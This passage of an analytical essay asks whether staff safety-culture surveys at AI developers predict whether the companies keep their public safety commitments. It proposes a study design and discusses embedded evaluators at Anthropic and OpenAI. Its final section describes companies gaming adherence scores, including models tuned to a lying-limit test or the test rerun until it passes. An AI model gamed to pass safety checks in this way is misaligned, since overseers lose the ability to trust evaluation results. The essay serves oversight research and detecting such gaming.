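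### Obstacles to applying the results to AI

Many workplace studies ask the same people about both culture and compliance. Someone who is happy at work may give favourable answers to both sets of questions, which creates shared-source bias. If each set of answers correlates at 0.5 with mood, mood alone will produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between the two, even if culture has no effect on compliance.

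Christian and colleagues looked for this bias and found no sign of it. Group climate correlated at 0.69 with safe behaviour measured by outside observers or records, and at 0.59 with behaviour workers reported themselves. For accidents, the correlations were −0.42 with official records and −0.21 with workers' own reports. This is reassuring, but some comparisons rest on only two or three studies. Among studies of individuals, 92% of outcome measures were self-reports, so there was little to compare them with.

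An AI study can avoid most of the problem by having outside assessors judge adherence without seeing the survey scores. It could also use a method from Guiso and colleagues, who worried that well-paid employees might rate everything favourably. They adjusted for answers to statements that should have little to do with integrity, such as "I can be myself around here", and still found a link between integrity and performance.

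Another obstacle is that none of these studies measured whether a company kept its public promises, which is different from whether a worker follows rules. A factory worker who wears goggles is following a rule that someone else made and can enforce, while a company that delays a launch to finish its tests is keeping a promise that it made itself and could withdraw.

The link does seem to hold for organisations as well as individuals, though. In five studies of 247 organisations, Christian and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between safety climate and safe behaviour, compared with 0.49 for individuals. The fraud results also suggest that the views of a large workforce can help predict the conduct of a few people, which a survey of an AI developer's staff would have to do.

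The most serious obstacle is the lack of inspectors. Nuclear inspectors examine every US plant and write down what they find, while much of an AI developer's record depends on what the company chooses to disclose. Errors in the record weaken any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the survey × reliability of the adherence record)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not due to measurement error. Suppose the true correlation between safety culture and adherence is 0.4 and the culture survey has a reliability of 0.8. If the adherence record were equally reliable, researchers would observe a correlation of 0.32. If the record's reliability were only 0.5, they would observe 0.25.

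Errors that depend on culture are worse, because they can bias the result in either direction. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of US workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment. An employer whose staff feel free to report injuries can therefore look more dangerous than one whose staff keep quiet. Ji and colleagues point out that unhappy employees may have the opposite effect, because they are more likely to expose wrongdoing. If unhappy staff at an AI developer leak more, the public will learn of more of its lapses, and the survey will seem to predict how often developers lapse when it is actually predicting how often their staff leak.

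### The size of the link to expect

The most informative studies measured culture first, compared groups or whole organisations, and took later outcomes from records. For injuries, Beus and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.24. The average was −0.27 for the nuclear sites a year after the survey, and −0.20 for inspectors' findings. Counting kept commitments instead of problems would reverse the sign, so an AI study that did this could be expected to find a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 if its records were as good as these. If its adherence record were only half as reliable, the range would fall to about 0.14 to 0.21.

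It is therefore reasonable to expect a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation might be higher for commitments that are hard to keep, since nearly every company keeps the easy ones. But if a study finds a correlation of 0.6, researchers should suspect that the survey and the adherence record overlap, or that staff were reacting in their survey answers to lapses they already knew about.

If survey scores and adherence had a correlation of 0.2, the company with the better score in a randomly chosen pair would also have the better adherence record about 56% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, it would do so 60% of the time. A survey this weakly predictive could help show whether culture matters across an industry, but it would be a poor way to decide which of two developers to trust.

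A correlation of this size is also far below the 0.58 that a study of twelve AI developers would need for statistical significance. Morrow and colleagues describe an earlier study with the same problem. Across 13 offshore oil and gas installations, better safety climates went with fewer accidents, as expected, but none of the correlations was significant.

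## Testing the link at AI developers

No published study appears to have compared staff surveys at frontier AI developers with how well those companies keep their public commitments. Outsiders have a patchy record of which commitments were kept or broken, but they have even less evidence about culture, with almost no staff data that distinguish one developer from another.

### Existing data on culture

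*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported on a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. Of the AI workers who responded, 82% had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%).

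A culture survey should ask about this kind of silence. But the headline figures combine AI workers into one group, so they can't be used to rank Anthropic against Meta. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so someone who stayed silent about a chatbot's poor arithmetic counts the same as someone who stayed silent about a failed weapons test.

The Future of Life Institute does have data on individual companies. For its AI Safety Index, it sent developers 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. The companies answered the questions themselves, so the replies reflect management's view of its policies. Three of the four indicators behind the Index's governance grade concern whistleblowing, and one of those three covers reporting culture and the company's track record. The institute found that Meta had a reasonable written policy but undermined it by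 enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Researchers could also use Glassdoor reviews, as Ji and colleagues did to study fraud. That would work better for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Google and Meta, where most reviewers probably have nothing to do with frontier models.

### A crude test with four companies

The governance grades are the closest available proxy for safety culture. Only four companies have both a grade in the Summer 2026 Index and a score from Wang and colleagues for the White House commitments.

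| Company | Governance grade | Rank | White House score | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 1 | 80.0% | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | C | 2 | 83.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Google | C- | 3 | 76.7% | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | D+ | 4 | 66.7% | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With n companies, the formula is:

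correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation here is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15), or 0.8. Four companies can be ranked in only 24 orders, and four of those orders agree with the governance ranking at least this well, so chance alone would produce a correlation this high 17% of the time. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

The result is also fragile. Only one point out of 30 separates OpenAI from Anthropic, and Anthropic from Google, and both gaps are well within the scorers' disagreements. The correlation would be 1 if OpenAI and Anthropic changed places, and 0.4 if Anthropic and Google did.

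The timing is also backwards, because the Index's evidence runs 17 months later than that of Wang and colleagues. The Index's experts could therefore have already known about companies' lapses and marked the companies down for them. Publishing more also raises a company's score on both measures.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework allows a similar check on seven companies. The four with governance grades above F had all published one by December 2025. Of the three with an F, xAI had published one, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. If the two companies without frameworks were picked at random from the seven, both would have an F one time in seven. This test is close to circular, because a company that publishes no framework also gives experts less governance to grade.

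### A better study

A proper test has to start before the promises fall due. It could run as follows:

1. List the commitments. Researchers write down every public commitment that falls due in the next two years, with its date or trigger and what would count as keeping it. Anthropic's next Risk Report, for example, is due by February 2027.
2. Measure culture. An outside body surveys staff, with separate questions about top executives and direct managers, and keeps the results sealed. It repeats the survey every six months.
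3. Record the circumstances. As each commitment falls due, researchers note the other factors that could affect the outcome.
4. Judge adherence. Two coders who have not seen the survey results code each outcome separately, under both a strict and a lenient rule, and report how often they agreed.
5. Compare. Researchers open the survey results and test whether they predict the outcomes, treating each commitment as one observation and grouping the observations by company.

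Writing the list is difficult because deadlines can be unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site, points out that the agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring require its for-profit arm to publish an annual report on progress toward its mission. The restructuring finished in late October 2025. Unless the agreements name a day, researchers have to decide in advance whether "annual" means by the anniversary or by the end of the following year. If they decide afterwards, they can choose the deadline that makes the report look punctual or late.

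The factors to record in the third step are these:

| Factor | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | Outside engineers estimate the delay and staff time needed, without knowing which company made the promise |
| Decision level | Whether executives or staff mostly control the outcome |
| Competitive pressure | Whether a rival's model has recently overtaken the company's best one on an independent ranking |
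| Legal force | Whether a lapse would break a law in force, and the maximum penalty |

All four factors vary between commitments at the same company, so researchers can separate their effects from that of culture. A company's wealth hardly changes over two years. If the richest developers also have the best survey scores, a comparison of eight companies can't show whether wealth or culture matters. Repeated surveys help because researchers can check whether a company keeps more commitments after its own scores rise.

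Grouping by company matters because one company's outcomes tend to resemble each other. A standard formula shows how much information this costs:

effective observations = total observations / (1 + (commitments per company − 1) × similarity)

The intraclass correlation measures how similar outcomes are within a company. It is 0 if a company's outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose eight companies have 40 commitments each and the correlation is 0.1. The 320 observations then provide only as much information as about 65 independent ones. Doubling the list to 80 commitments per company raises that figure to only 72. Adding companies would help far more, but there are few to add, so the study should also survey individual teams and match them to the commitments they control.

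Some companies will refuse to let anyone survey their staff, and those that agree may have less to hide. Researchers should still code adherence at the companies that refuse. If those companies keep fewer promises, the survey has missed the low end of adherence, and the link between adherence and safety culture will probably look weaker than it is.

### Results for and against

Researchers should publish what they would accept as evidence before anyone sees the survey results. The link would gain real support if companies with better survey scores kept more of their demanding voluntary promises, if that difference appeared under both coding rules, and if survey scores predicted future lapses better than past lapses did. It would gain further support if staff ratings of executives predicted executives' decisions better than they predicted routine paperwork.

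A precise estimate close to zero for the association between safety culture and keeping promises that demand a sacrifice would count against the link. A safety culture survey that predicted whether developers published documents on time, but not whether they delayed launches, would also count against it, because the survey would probably be measuring good administration.

A result that is not statistically significant would be very weak evidence for or against the link. Suppose the four companies with the best scores keep 60% of their hard promises and the other four keep 50%. With 40 hard promises per company and the same similarity of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval would extend at least 24 percentage points on either side of that ten-point gap. A first study of this size could detect only a very large effect, so its main use would be to test whether the coding works and to measure how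 similar a company's outcomes are to each other.

### Checking from inside

Many of the most informative commitments concern internal work that outside coders can't see. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, partly to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge and doubts that it will work.

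Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

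METR's work on Anthropic's August Risk Report shows what inside access can add. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

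A coder who had only the public report could not have known that Anthropic had expressed this doubt in private. Coding that report as "kept in part" is now defensible, although the public sentence did match the central estimate.

The same episode shows the limits on publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing, but readers had to take those conclusions largely on trust.

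### OpenAI's narrower terms

In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its pilot lasts six weeks, OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

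Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who haven't been pre-approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One critic told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

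Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's programme does not meet Altman's promise but plausibly meets the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. This is the best reading of the terms. A list of commitments should enter the two separately and code the Accord as "kept" and Altman's promise as "kept in part" until OpenAI widens the access or abandons the plan.

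OpenAI's four assessors are studying how models behave, how well OpenAI's tests and monitors catch bad behaviour, and what happens inside models during training. None of their projects is a general check on whether the company keeps its promises. The assessors could fairly easily extend their work to include this, by comparing dated test records with the date on which executives approved a launch, or by looking up whether OpenAI privately assigned the risk tiers missing from its system cards.

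Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building such work around safety claims that assessors can verify or falsify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly check. Her objection applies much less to a promise to take a defined action by a set date, because an assessor can check whether the company kept it without determining how dangerous the model is.

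Assessors could also avoid many redactions by publishing only a one-word code for each commitment, such as "kept" or "late", because these codes reveal few trade secrets. They would also publish the number of codes the company withheld. Apollo's terms already bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Two of OpenAI's other rules would cause problems. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a manager had overruled the testers, OpenAI could refuse to confirm it, and Apollo could report only the refusal. That makes embedded assessors at OpenAI a poor source of published culture data for now. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.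 This is sensible for security flaws, but assessors need to code each commitment as it stood on its due date. Otherwise, a test that the company runs a month late will be recorded as a kept commitment.

Gyges' main complaint is about METR's independence. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence that these ties don't stop it from reaching unwelcome conclusions, but Anthropic still has influence over METR because it can end the arrangement. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, which isn't yet feasible.

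Inside access also creates a bias, because assessors will find lapses at Anthropic and OpenAI that nobody could find at xAI. Researchers should therefore compare companies on what outsiders can see and analyse the inside findings separately.

### Before and after the law

Researchers can compare adherence before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The eleven releases from 2025 and 2026 whose system cards an assessor can already code give a first, rough comparison:

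| Coding rule | Cards on time in 2025 | Cards on time in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Lenient | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Punctuality improved under both rules, but chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large about one time in five. The mix of companies also changed, since xAI's late card for Grok 4 is in the 2025 group and Anthropic appears only in 2026.

A better test would compare promises that the law made binding with promises it left voluntary at the same companies. Suppose companies kept 60% of both kinds before the law, and afterwards kept 90% of the binding ones and 70% of the voluntary ones. Public pressure or better organisation could explain the 10-point rise that both groups share. The other 20 points would be the estimated effect of the law. This estimate would be too high if the law had led companies to move staff from voluntary to required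 safety work, because that would have lowered the voluntary rate.

The law's start date is also an imperfect cutoff, because the Future of Life Institute notes that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Researchers should therefore treat the months between the law's passage and its start as a separate period. They should also mark August 2026, when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers.

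The comparison also tests whether adherence reveals culture. If legal penalties make careless companies behave like careful ones, survey scores should predict adherence to binding promises less well after January 2026, but predict adherence to voluntary ones about as well as before. If the scores predict both equally well before and after that date, the survey may be measuring something other than culture, such as the size of a company's legal department.

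### Gaming the criterion

Once investors or regulators use adherence scores, companies will have a reason to improve their scores without improving their conduct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies already control their White House scores by choosing what to publish.

The easiest way for a developer to raise its adherence rate is to make its promises less precise. Suppose that Corvane, the invented developer, makes 20 promises in its first framework. Outsiders can check 16 of them, and Corvane keeps 12 of those. Its next version also has 20 promises, but outsiders can check only eight, of which Corvane keeps seven. Its adherence rises from 75% to 88%, while the number of promises it verifiably keeps falls from 12 to seven. Assessors can detect this by reporting the number of checkable promises next to the percentage. Two readers should independently decide which promises in each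 new version name a verifiable action, date or number.

A company can also publish an incomplete system card on release day and fill it in later. Assessors can detect this by scoring the card's first version against a fixed list of questions, such as whether it gives results for each dangerous capability the framework covers, how long outside testers had, and what the company left out. A card that gains half its safety results a month after release is effectively late, even if the first version was published on time. If a company's cards become more punctual but less complete, the company has probably shifted effort from completing the cards to meeting the deadline.

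A single narrow pass on a numerical limit, such as Grok 4.1 Thinking's on xAI's limit on lying, means little. But if many models finished just inside their limits and hardly any finished just outside, the most likely explanation would be that companies had tuned the models to the test or rerun it until they passed. An assessor embedded at a company could check how many times it ran the test.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own criteria and protect them against gaming. To test adherence, researchers could give a third party the full list of commitments and, after the due dates have passed, draw a random sample to examine in depth. A company that didn't know which commitments would be in the sample would have to keep all of them to be sure of a good score.
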